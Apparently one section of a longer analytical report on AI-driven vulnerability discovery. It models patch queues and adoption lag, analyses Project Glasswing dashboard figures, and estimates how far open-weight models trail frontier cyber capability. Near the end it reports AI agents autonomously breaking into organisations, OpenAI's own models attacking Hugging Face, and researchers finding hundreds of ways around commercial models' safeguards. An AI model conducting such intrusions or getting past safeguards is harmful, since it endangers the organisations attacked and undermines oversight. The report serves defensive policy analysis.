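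Another problem is that the model only allows break-ins through flaws in the backlog. In the model, a hidden flaw is harmless until someone finds it and adds it to the queue, so faster discovery can only raise the risk of a break-in. That may be reasonable if attackers learn about flaws from leaked reports, but it leaves out attackers who find hidden flaws independently, the ones early access is meant to beat.

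*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a race between attackers and the repair team. In the model, if AI quadruples the rates at which flaws appear, attackers exploit them and defenders patch them, successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time, while the typical number of open flaws stays the same. If the defenders have no AI, successful exploits rise to 13.23.

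The last figure can't be right, because over the long run flaws must leave the queue as fast as they enter it. In that example, 20 flaws arrive per unit of time and defenders can patch at most 2.5, so at least 17.5 must be exploited. The fourfold rise is more reliable because it follows from speeding everything up by the same factor, but it requires flaws to arrive four times as fast. If flaws still arrived at the original rate of five per unit of time, attackers could not keep exploiting 8.24.

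If everything happens four times as fast, defenders still win the same share of the races, but the same events take place in a quarter of the time. If the hazard is constant, safe time also shrinks to a quarter, so a year becomes three months.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more alarming result with a model in which attackers attract more attackers, as might happen after someone publishes an exploit. In this model, the average number of exploits a flaw suffers before defenders patch it is finite only if the attackers' net growth rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the repair capacity they have left after dealing with new arrivals.

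In the paper's example, attackers grow at 0.15, defenders discover flaws at 0.25 and spare repair capacity is 0.20. A flaw suffers 34 exploits on average. Doubling the main rates on both sides raises discovery to 0.50 and spare repair capacity to 1.20, but it also raises attacker growth to 0.55, and the average becomes infinite. Most flaws still suffer a limited number of exploits, but a few stay hidden so long, and suffer so many, that the average is infinite.

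Attacker growth nearly quadruples because the example doubles how fast attackers arrive but not how fast each one carries out an exploit and leaves. If AI also doubled the rate at which attackers exploit and leave, the formula would give about 6.6 exploits per flaw, compared with 34 without AI. If it doubled the rate at which new flaws appear as well, the result would return to 34, in half the time. A claim that equal AI progress favours attackers therefore means little unless it specifies which activities AI accelerates. Cosandal and colleagues also consider attackers who gradually lose interest in a flaw, in which case the average stays finite.

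Repair times are easier to check against data. Yun and colleagues studied 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024 and found that very long delays were much more common than the standard formula predicts. Under that formula, an unfixed flaw is as likely to get a fix this week as it was in its first week. The steps in the release game follow the same rule, so an average of 10.2 rounds may look acceptable while some flaws stay open for years, and an attacker who needs only one way in can look for those flaws.

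An estimator could also work out a project's repair capacity from its public records. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) uses the dates of reports and fixes to infer how many people are fixing flaws and how fast they work. It reports an accuracy of 91% to 96%. The data contain no exploits, so the fit supports estimates only about the defenders.

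### Does fixing flaws use up the supply?

Patching has a lasting effect if the supply of flaws shrinks, or if those that remain are harder to find. Rescorla questioned whether this happens in his 2005 article *Is finding security holes a good idea?* According to Landolt and colleagues' summary, he found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws makes software substantially better. If a program has so many flaws that an attacker would almost never find the one a defender has just fixed, the patch prevents very little. Publishing it also gives attackers an exploit to use against everyone who is slow to install it.

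Even when the number of flaws is fixed, finding and fixing them all can take a long time. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that get around a model's safeguards, but its calculation also applies to software flaws. Suppose there are *N* flaws, each test hits one of them at random, and each repair fixes only the flaw that the test hit. When *k* flaws remain, finding the next one takes *N*/*k* tests on average, so finding them all takes an average of *N* × *H*(*N*) tests, where *H*(*N*) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*.

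With 100 flaws, that comes to about 519 tests. Finding the first 50 flaws takes about 69 tests, while finding the last one takes 100. A defender who fixed half the flaws in the first month would therefore have done much less than half the work.

Ruling out an entire type of programming mistake can achieve far more than patching each instance. If the 100 flaws belong to ten families of equal size and each repair fixes a whole family, the expected number of tests falls from 519 to about 29. Both figures assume that old repairs keep working and that nobody introduces new flaws.

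Defenders may not have to find the last flaw if attackers give up looking. Majumdar and Chavan turn to this in the second half of their paper, with a game in which the defender first commits to a level of protection and the attacker then decides how hard to search. The attacker stops searching when

*m* × *μ* ≥ *v* × *r* / *c*.

Here *m* is the rate at which defenders find and neutralise a flaw before an attack, and *μ* is the rate at which they repair the system after a break-in. The attacker gains *v* per unit of time inside the system, *r* is the productivity of the search, and *c* is what each unit of search effort costs. If AI made searching ten times as productive, defenders would need to raise the product of their two rates tenfold, for instance by making each about 3.2 times faster. This kind of deterrence might work on criminals after money, but it would be much less useful against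 someone who wants to cause a catastrophe and places enormous value on success.

The number of flaws that can be found also depends on the model used to search. Landolt and colleagues cite a report that Mozilla found roughly ten times as many Firefox flaws with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6. Some of the difference may come from how hard Mozilla searched, but it suggests that a new model can find many flaws in a program where its predecessor found few. Defenders would then have to repeat their hardening campaign with each new generation of models, and they would need access to each one before attackers.

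Rescorla's doubt is weakest where attackers and defenders find the same flaws, and in 2026 there is a good deal of evidence that people using AI find the same ones. Douglas Bagnall, a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated in May that perhaps a third of its valid security bugs had been reported more than once (Bagnall, 2026). He was replying, in the same mailing-list thread as Stanley, to an engineer who had seen independent groups report the same flaw while it was still secret. Anand, as The Decoder recounts, said he was the eleventh person in six weeks to report a flaw that let customers of an online store pay nothing.

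New documentation for the Linux kernel, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, also warns that when bugs are found with AI, several researchers find the same ones at once, "often on the same day". Torvalds, who leads the project, blamed the duplication on different people running the same tools.

Duplicate reports give a rough estimate of how many flaws are left. Suppose every flaw in Samba were equally easy to find and everyone searched independently. If a third of the flaws found had two or more reporters, about 47% of all the flaws would still be unreported. The true share is probably higher, because the easiest flaws account for most of the duplicates and people using the same tools are likely to miss the same hard ones.

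Frequent rediscovery could make hardening more effective. If attackers use similar tools, defenders will probably find first the same flaws that attackers would have found first, so fixing half of the flaws could remove more than half of the danger. This counteracts the problem from the previous section, where an intruder needs only one way in, though nobody has measured which effect is stronger. These reports of rediscovery come from people who chose to disclose what they found, and a state that builds its own tools may find different flaws.

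It also means that defenders have less time to fix each flaw. For example, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors so that they could patch a kernel flaw together. Other people had independently found the same class of flaw and published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready.

Maintainers disagree about how to handle AI-found bugs. The Linux kernel project now requires people to report them publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list*. Bagnall sees a reason to keep coordinating fixes, even if the flaws are no longer secret. AI makes it easier to turn a patch into an exploit, so the first project to ship a fix can expose every other project that shares the flaw.

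## How long fixes take to reach the systems that need them

*Adoption lag* is the time between when a fix or defensive tool becomes available and when it is in use where it is needed. For a patch, the lag starts when the developer releases it. For an AI model that finds flaws, the lag starts when defenders get the model, and it includes the time between discovering a flaw and repairing the affected machine. Until the machine is repaired, an attacker can exploit the flaw, and this period is the machine's *exposure window*.

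A short delay can greatly reduce the safe time a fix adds. In the earlier illustration of a growing hazard, cutting the hazard to a tenth adds 9.6 months of safe time if the cut takes effect immediately. The same cut adds 8.6 months if it arrives one month late, 7.0 if two months late, and 4.2 if three months late. The risk budget runs out after about 3.7 months, so a cut that arrives after that adds no safe time.

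### Where the time goes

Fixing a flaw involves three stages besides writing, testing and installing a patch. The first is triage, when someone reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is. The second is disclosure, when the finder tells the software's maintainers. The third is procurement, just before installation, when organisations that run the software may have to buy a support contract, a newer device or something else they need to use the patch.

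AI has sped up discovery the most, which comes before any of these stages. It has also begun to speed up patch writing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), many companies with early access to Mythos Preview use it to write patches and to check new code before release. Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, suggests a fix for each flaw it finds, but SecurityWeek reports that a person must approve the fix before deployment. Triage still depends heavily on human experts, and installation often has to wait for someone to approve and schedule the change.

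### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the best-documented case of this lag. Anthropic started it on 7 April 2026 with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare.

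The partners mostly search their own software and rarely publish what they find. Anthropic itself searches open-source software and publishes the totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Six outside security firms reproduce the flaws and write reports for the maintainers. Some flaws go to maintainers without this check, often because the maintainers asked for all findings.

The table compares the dashboard on 2 November with its first version. The main May totals come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing list post that copied them the day after they appeared. The other May counts come from a mirror of the page by Anthropic (2026). The last three rows are calculated from the others.

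| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6.1% | 12.4% |
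| Patches as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Over these 164 days, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog tripled. There were about 149 new reports and 23 new patches a week. At that patching rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

Many of the reports are recent, and maintainers usually have 90 days to respond, but this explains only part of the backlog. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, 61% would still have no known patch more than five months later. Some of the reports were probably duplicates or false alarms, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them without review.

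Anthropic calls human triage "the rate limiting step", and reporting appears to be slow too. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. That gap of 4,147 was up from 1,259 in May. Somebody else had already reported some of the 4,147, but Anthropic says that many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Maintainers are also falling behind. They had acknowledged 91% of the reports in May and 71% in November.

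### What the dashboard misses

The patch count is probably too low, because some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic then has to find the fix by scanning the code with Claude. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the total number of reports was lower in November than in October because many reports turned out to be duplicates of other Anthropic findings. Maintainers had still received those duplicates, so the report count understates the work that Anthropic gave them.

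A simple count also treats every flaw as equally dangerous. In May, Anthropic estimated that 530 of the 1,596 reported flaws were of high or critical severity. Maintainers had patched 75 of these, or 14%, but only 22 of the other 1,066, or 2%. If they still fix the worst flaws first, patching 12% of the flaws removes more than 12% of the danger.

Claude's severity ratings are unreliable. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares them with maintainers' ratings of the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that high. A maintainer who can't trust the rating has to read every report to find the urgent ones.

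Garrity, the programme's most persistent critic, works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them new since September. He takes these figures from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Over the same period, the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208, from 421 to 629.

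Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the two sources and explains that the 629 includes every fix maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. Some ledger entries also seem to be out of date. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) lists 4,866 entries as reported but not fixed. Adding the 217 fixes gives 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's total for reports. So about 400 of the flaws that Garrity treats as unfixed probably have a patch.

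Garrity's complaint about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Anthropic now offers maintainers a scanner whose results they triage themselves. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of its reports and decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. This is consistent with the 94.2% true positive rate on Anthropic's dashboard, which covers only flaws that outside firms reviewed and includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. According to Cornelißen, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public since late October, because it was getting too many.

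Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have fixed them in time. The count fits either explanation, so on its own it is weak evidence about how much hardening reduced the hazard.

### Fixing your own code

Companies can fix flaws much faster in software they own. Mozilla fixed its 271 Mythos flaws in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic reported in May that customers had used Claude Security with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week. Open-source maintainers averaged 23 patches a week for the flaws on the dashboard.

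Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to who does the work. A company can assign its own engineers to a flaw, while an open-source project usually relies on volunteers who learn about it through coordinated disclosure. The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not say how many companies were involved or how many flaws they left unpatched. Still, it suggests that the lag depends heavily on who controls the code and that a better model would not remove it.

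Some companies are therefore offering to maintain open source software. In TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026), Red Hat and IBM describe a $5 billion project with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and supply tested patches. Chainguard, a software security company, promises $50 million and 100 engineers and wants to become the maintainer of last resort for abandoned projects.

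### From a patch to a patched machine

Anthropic warns that a flaw counted as patched may still be present on many machines. In some cases, users can't install the fix because developers have added it to the main version of their code but not to any released version. Security researcher Roi Nisimi calls these cases backport gaps (Bressers, 2026, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*). They are now very easy to find, so an attacker can study the fix while users are still waiting for it.

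The most quoted figure for how long organisations take to install fixes comes from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. In the 2026 edition, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, the median time to patch a flaw fully is 43 days, up from 32 the year before. The data come from more than 13,000 organisations and cover flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to be exploited. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. The median presumably leaves out the flaws that were not fully fixed, so the typical wait would be longer than 43 days.

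These figures end in October 2025, so they can't show what Mythos Preview has changed. By then, the median organisation already had 16 of the listed flaws to patch, up from 11.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports a median fix time of only nine days. Abbasi works for Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with over a billion records. The median is probably this low because Qualys counts each copy of a flaw separately, while Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only once an organisation has fixed every copy. The median has held steady, so organisations do not seem to be working more slowly, but the number of copies grew by 78% in a year, to 527 million. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of the copies were still open, up from 27% in 2024.

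More patches could make the lag worse. If the people who install patches are already at full capacity, every patch for a minor flaw delays a more important one. Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, shipped over five times as many patches as usual in one release.

### Why the median misleads

Abbasi reports that about 9% of the copies, or 47 million, have no prospect of a fix soon. As with the repair times that Yun and colleagues studied, a constant rate does not fit, because if 35% were still open after four weeks, a constant rate would leave only about one in a thousand open after six months. Compared with the Qualys data, the steady nine-week rollout in the release game is too slow in the first month and far too optimistic afterwards.

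The slowest machines to be patched can have a large effect on safe time, even though they don't change the median patch time. Suppose a patch cuts the hazard from a machine by 90%, but 9% of machines never get it. If every machine contributes equally to the total hazard, that total falls to 0.91 × 0.1 + 0.09, or about 18% of its original level. In the earlier illustration, this reduces the time bought from 9.6 months to 6.6, a larger loss than if every machine were patched two months late.

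The loss is greater if the attacker needs only one way in. If an organisation has 20 machines, each with an independent 9% chance of being unpatched, there is an 85% chance that at least one is unpatched. Unpatched machines are probably concentrated in badly run organisations, so the average organisation's chance of having at least one would be lower. An attacker who will accept any victim can look for those badly run organisations, but one who wants to take down a particular power grid has to deal with that grid's machines, which neither median describes.

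### Attacks that come before the patch

Mandiant, Google's incident response company, measures the time between a developer's release of a patch and attackers' exploitation of the flaw. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean for 2025 was −7 days, meaning that exploitation came a week before the patch on average. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

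Other accounts misstate this figure. The Costa Rica News gives it as "under seven days", which would leave defenders up to a week to install the patch. A Red Hat manager told TechTarget that attackers exploit bugs seven days before anyone knows they exist, but a developer can know about a flaw for weeks before a patch is ready.

The mean can be negative even when attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. For example, if they exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is −7 days. The mean also covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so a defender can't use it to estimate how soon attackers will exploit a typical flaw.

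The seven days also can't be added to Verizon's 43 to get 50 days of exposure, because one number is a mean and the other a median, and Verizon counts from the time an organisation detects the flaw. The Mandiant figure does show that faster installation can't solve the whole problem. For example, The Costa Rica News reports that a cloud provider saw an attempt to exploit a set of flaws in the programming language PHP on 17 October 2026, four days before the patch came out. Only finding the flaws earlier or writing the patch faster could have closed that gap.

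### Buying and replacing equipment

Verizon and Qualys start counting when someone detects or lists a flaw, and neither reports procurement time separately. Procurement could determine how soon public bodies and industrial sites are protected, so an estimator has to add that time from other records.

Organisations also have to get the defensive tools, and a better model does not speed that up. Power and water companies were poorly represented in Glasswing until June, eight weeks after the launch. About 200 organisations had access by then, but Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools. In Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing, and your patch cycle wasn't built for*, Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance says that companies ideally need approved suppliers, enterprise subscriptions and staff training before they can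 use AI agents for security.

Industrial equipment can take longer to patch. Suppose a water plant can shut down its control system for maintenance only once a year. A patch that comes out at a random time waits six months on average, however quickly AI found the flaw. In the illustration, the risk budget would run out well before then. If the manufacturer no longer supports the equipment, the plant may have to replace it before it can get a patch at all.

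Government deadlines do not always cover the installation of fixes. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, duties to report vulnerabilities began on 11 September 2026 (TNW, 2026), but reporting a flaw sooner helps only if someone then fixes it. Abbasi says that three years of extra tools and pressure from mandates have not raised the limit on how fast organisations patch. His own data are less discouraging, since patching got faster until 2024 and slowed when the number of flaws jumped.

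### Faster updates and faulty patches

Automatic updates would get fixes installed sooner, including on many of the machines that now wait longest for them. Anthropic advises developers to make updates as easy to install as possible and organisations to spend less time testing them. Abbasi, whose company sells software that installs fixes without waiting for human approval, wants fixes to be installed that way.

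The argument against automatic updates is that a bad update would spread as fast as a fix. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. An attacker who took over an automatic update system could do worse.

How long an organisation should wait before installing a patch depends on the risk that the patch is faulty and the risk of an attack in the meantime. Suppose a new patch has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault, and each day that others use it halves the chance that such a fault is still undiscovered. Suppose also that an unpatched machine has a 0.1% chance of being attacked each day, and that an attack and a fault do equal damage. Waiting one day cuts the risk from faults by 0.5 percentage points and adds 0.1 points of risk from attacks. The second day cuts the risk from faults by 0.25 points and the third by 0.125,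 which is still more than the 0.1 points each day adds. The fourth day would cut it by only about 0.06, so the organisation should install the patch after three days.

If AI raises the daily chance of attack to 1%, the organisation should install the patch immediately, because even one day of waiting does more harm than good. But if a fault would do ten times as much damage as an attack, as it might in a power station, waiting three days is again best. A single rule for all systems would therefore be a mistake. The calculation also assumes that somebody else installs the patch first and discovers the fault, which wouldn't happen if everyone waited three days.

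Some protection doesn't depend on patches. A flaw discovered in 2021 in Log4j, a widely used logging program, affected companies everywhere. According to the Cloud Security Alliance briefing that Help Net Security describes, blocking unexpected outgoing connections stopped every public exploit for the flaw, so organisations that already blocked them were protected from those exploits before installing a patch.

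## How quickly attackers catch up and adapt

A head start ends when attackers get a model about as good as the defenders'. It can end earlier if attackers find targets and methods for which a weaker model is good enough. Researchers can test how fast other models catch up. Adaptation, in which attackers find other ways to do what a defence has blocked, is harder to measure because it shows up only in later attacks.

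### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so releasing one makes its capabilities available to every attacker. Its developer can't monitor or ban users, as the developer of a closed model can, and can't take the model back. Users can also often remove its safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, pairs each open-weight model with an older closed model that scores about the same, then counts the months between their releases. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the lag was four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

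The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, also rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability as similar to Opus 4.6's. The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

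One of these networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. A model with a 98% chance of passing each step would complete all 32 in 52% of attempts, while one with a 95% chance would do so in only 19%. The two would look almost equally good on short tasks. These figures are simplified, since a model can retry a failed step in a real attempt. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

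The difference between four and seven months is also less precise than it looks. AISI can only match GLM-5.2 to existing models, and matching it to Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.6, one rank higher, adds three months. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). The results below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. One of the two tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser.

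| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws exploited to the highest level | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 similar networks could expect to get through about ten, though the chance against any one chosen target would be poor. The rate against real companies would probably be lower. TechInformed points out that the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

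The Decoder suggests that Moonshot's training methods may explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than at other tasks. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training its model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called *distillation*. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's outputs would contain little about advanced hacking for Kimi K3 to learn from. If this is right, safeguards on a public model delay imitators as well as users, and the head start in cybersecurity could last longer than the lead in general ability.

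Measurements disagree on whether open-weight models lag further behind in cyber ability than in general capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in general capability from January to May 2026. In October, its *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, which fits the idea of a longer cyber lag. But CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as similar overall to a model from December 2025 and similar in cyber ability to one from February 2026, so that model's cyber lag was shorter.

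### How a jump at the frontier changes the lag

A lag in months is easier to interpret alongside the rate at which frontier models are improving. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. If the hazard grew at the same rate as task length, which nobody has shown, the revision would reduce the maximum safe time that any given hardening effort could provide by 41%.

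If the length of tasks that frontier models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a frontier model can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as a model four to seven months behind can. When frontier progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger difference in ability.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, and AISI could not say whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its tests were nearly too easy to settle the question. Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of all the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The trend before Mythos Preview is more robust, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

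Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview is roughly seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. The estimate uses an index of about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measures how well models build exploits. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the old trend, the additional seven months means they will reach Mythos Preview's level 11 to 14 months after April 2026, between March and June 2027. Epoch's full interval widens that range to between November 2026 and December 2027. An open-weight developer could make a similar jump and get there sooner, and AISI warns that its past measurements can't predict whether one will.

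The jump also explains why GLM-5.3 can look no closer to the frontier than its predecessor. Z.ai announced it in August, and if Epoch measures the lag from that date, the model matched closed models from January or February. The next big improvement in closed models was Mythos Preview. Until an open-weight model matches it, the lag grows by a month every month, even if open-weight models keep improving.

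Epoch is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at *finding* flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average, but defenders had also begun to spend far more looking for them. When the maintainers of curl tried Mythos Preview on code that other AI tools had already searched, it found one minor flaw. The security start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier when someone has already picked out the right code, so AISLE's result doesn't show that those models would have found the flaws in a whole program.

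The selected defenders may therefore have had a long head start in building exploits but a much shorter one in finding flaws to patch, which is what they mainly need to do. An exploit still helps a defender by proving that a flaw is real, which saves triage time.

### From April to November 2026

The main events since Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview are:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Weeks since launch |
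|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic launches Project Glasswing | 0 |
| April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also exceeds AISI's trend | under 4 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | 9 |
| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | 10 |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3, with the weights due by 27 July | 14 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and delays its weights by two weeks | 18 |
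| 27 August | PaperCut warns that attackers are exploiting its print software | 20 |
| 21 October | PHP patches the flaws known as PHP2Shell | 28 |
| 16 November | Google describes an automated attack system found on an exposed server | 32 |

On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. That window runs from December 2026 to June 2027, so it was too early in mid-November to judge the forecast. The window overlaps with the March to June range calculated above.

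OpenAI came close much sooner. According to Epoch, GPT-5.5 was about as good at cyber tasks as an early version of Mythos Preview, but clearly behind the version defenders received. By early August, researchers had used OpenAI's models to build exploits for PHP2Shell. The head start over the nearest closed competitor therefore lasted weeks or a few months, while open-weight models were still behind on Epoch's index in October. The release game's recommended 168-day window would have closed on 22 September, after OpenAI had come close but while open-weight models were still behind.

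Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai voluntarily held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Two weeks would be enough to install an urgent patch but not to work through the Glasswing backlog.

Some attackers can get a capability before any open-weight model offers it, by misusing a closed model. In July, researchers used one of OpenAI's commercial models to find and exploit two flaws in WordPress, software that runs many websites. The work took just over ten hours and cost about $25, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards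 of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This access is less dependable than owning a copy of a model, because the developer can fix the weaknesses and ban the users it catches.

### What attackers were actually using

PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Researchers at the security firm Calif used a mix of AI and human expertise to build exploits for them in early August, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which recounts WIRED's reporting. People had known about some of the underlying problems since 2024 but had judged them too complex to exploit. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the flaws independently.

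The flaws were due to be disclosed on 22 October, but according to Pentest-Tools.com's *PHP2Shell*, details leaked on 20 October, so PHP released its fixes a day early. By then, defenders had had about eleven weeks to prepare. Amazon had already seen attempted attacks on 17 October. The security company Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes after the announcement, and millions soon afterwards.

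Amazon doesn't know how the attackers behind the early attempts learned of the flaws (Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk*), so the attempts don't prove that attackers had caught up with the best models. The attackers might have found the flaws with AI, heard about them from someone involved, or worked from the older discussion among PHP's maintainers, who had known about the issue for two years (Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*).

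A small test by the security firm Hacktron suggests that open-weight models are worse than closed models at adapting exploits to new targets. In Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, five models received a working exploit and had to adapt it to a realistic website. Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within hours. GLM-5.3 had not succeeded after more than 20 hours, and two other open-weight models made less progress. A single task is weak evidence, but an attacker would have to do similar work for each new victim.

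Few confirmed break-ins followed. In Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly says that attackers had run code on decoy servers under favourable conditions, and that confirmed compromises usually come to light weeks or months later. Another reason, according to Hacktron, is that many people who could exploit a flaw don't, because stolen data is hard to sell and crime carries a risk of prison.

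There is direct evidence that attackers use weaker models. GreyNoise, which monitors internet attacks, found that hundreds of AI agents running on a DeepSeek model had broken into organisations that used PaperCut's print software. AISI had rated DeepSeek's V4-Pro as comparable to Opus 4.5 on short tasks, several months behind the pre-Mythos frontier. Taiwan's government confirmed that autonomous agents had compromised 85 accounts in about four days in July, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*.

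The July break-in at Hugging Face involved frontier models, but they were OpenAI's own, so the incident is poor evidence about what criminals can obtain. It does show that withholding a model from outsiders gives no protection against attacks by the model itself.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, and that little had changed more than a month after its release. The October disclosures followed, including PHP2Shell and serious flaws in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it, and accepts that he should have defined "fine" more precisely. He still expects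 people to muddle through, at considerable expense.

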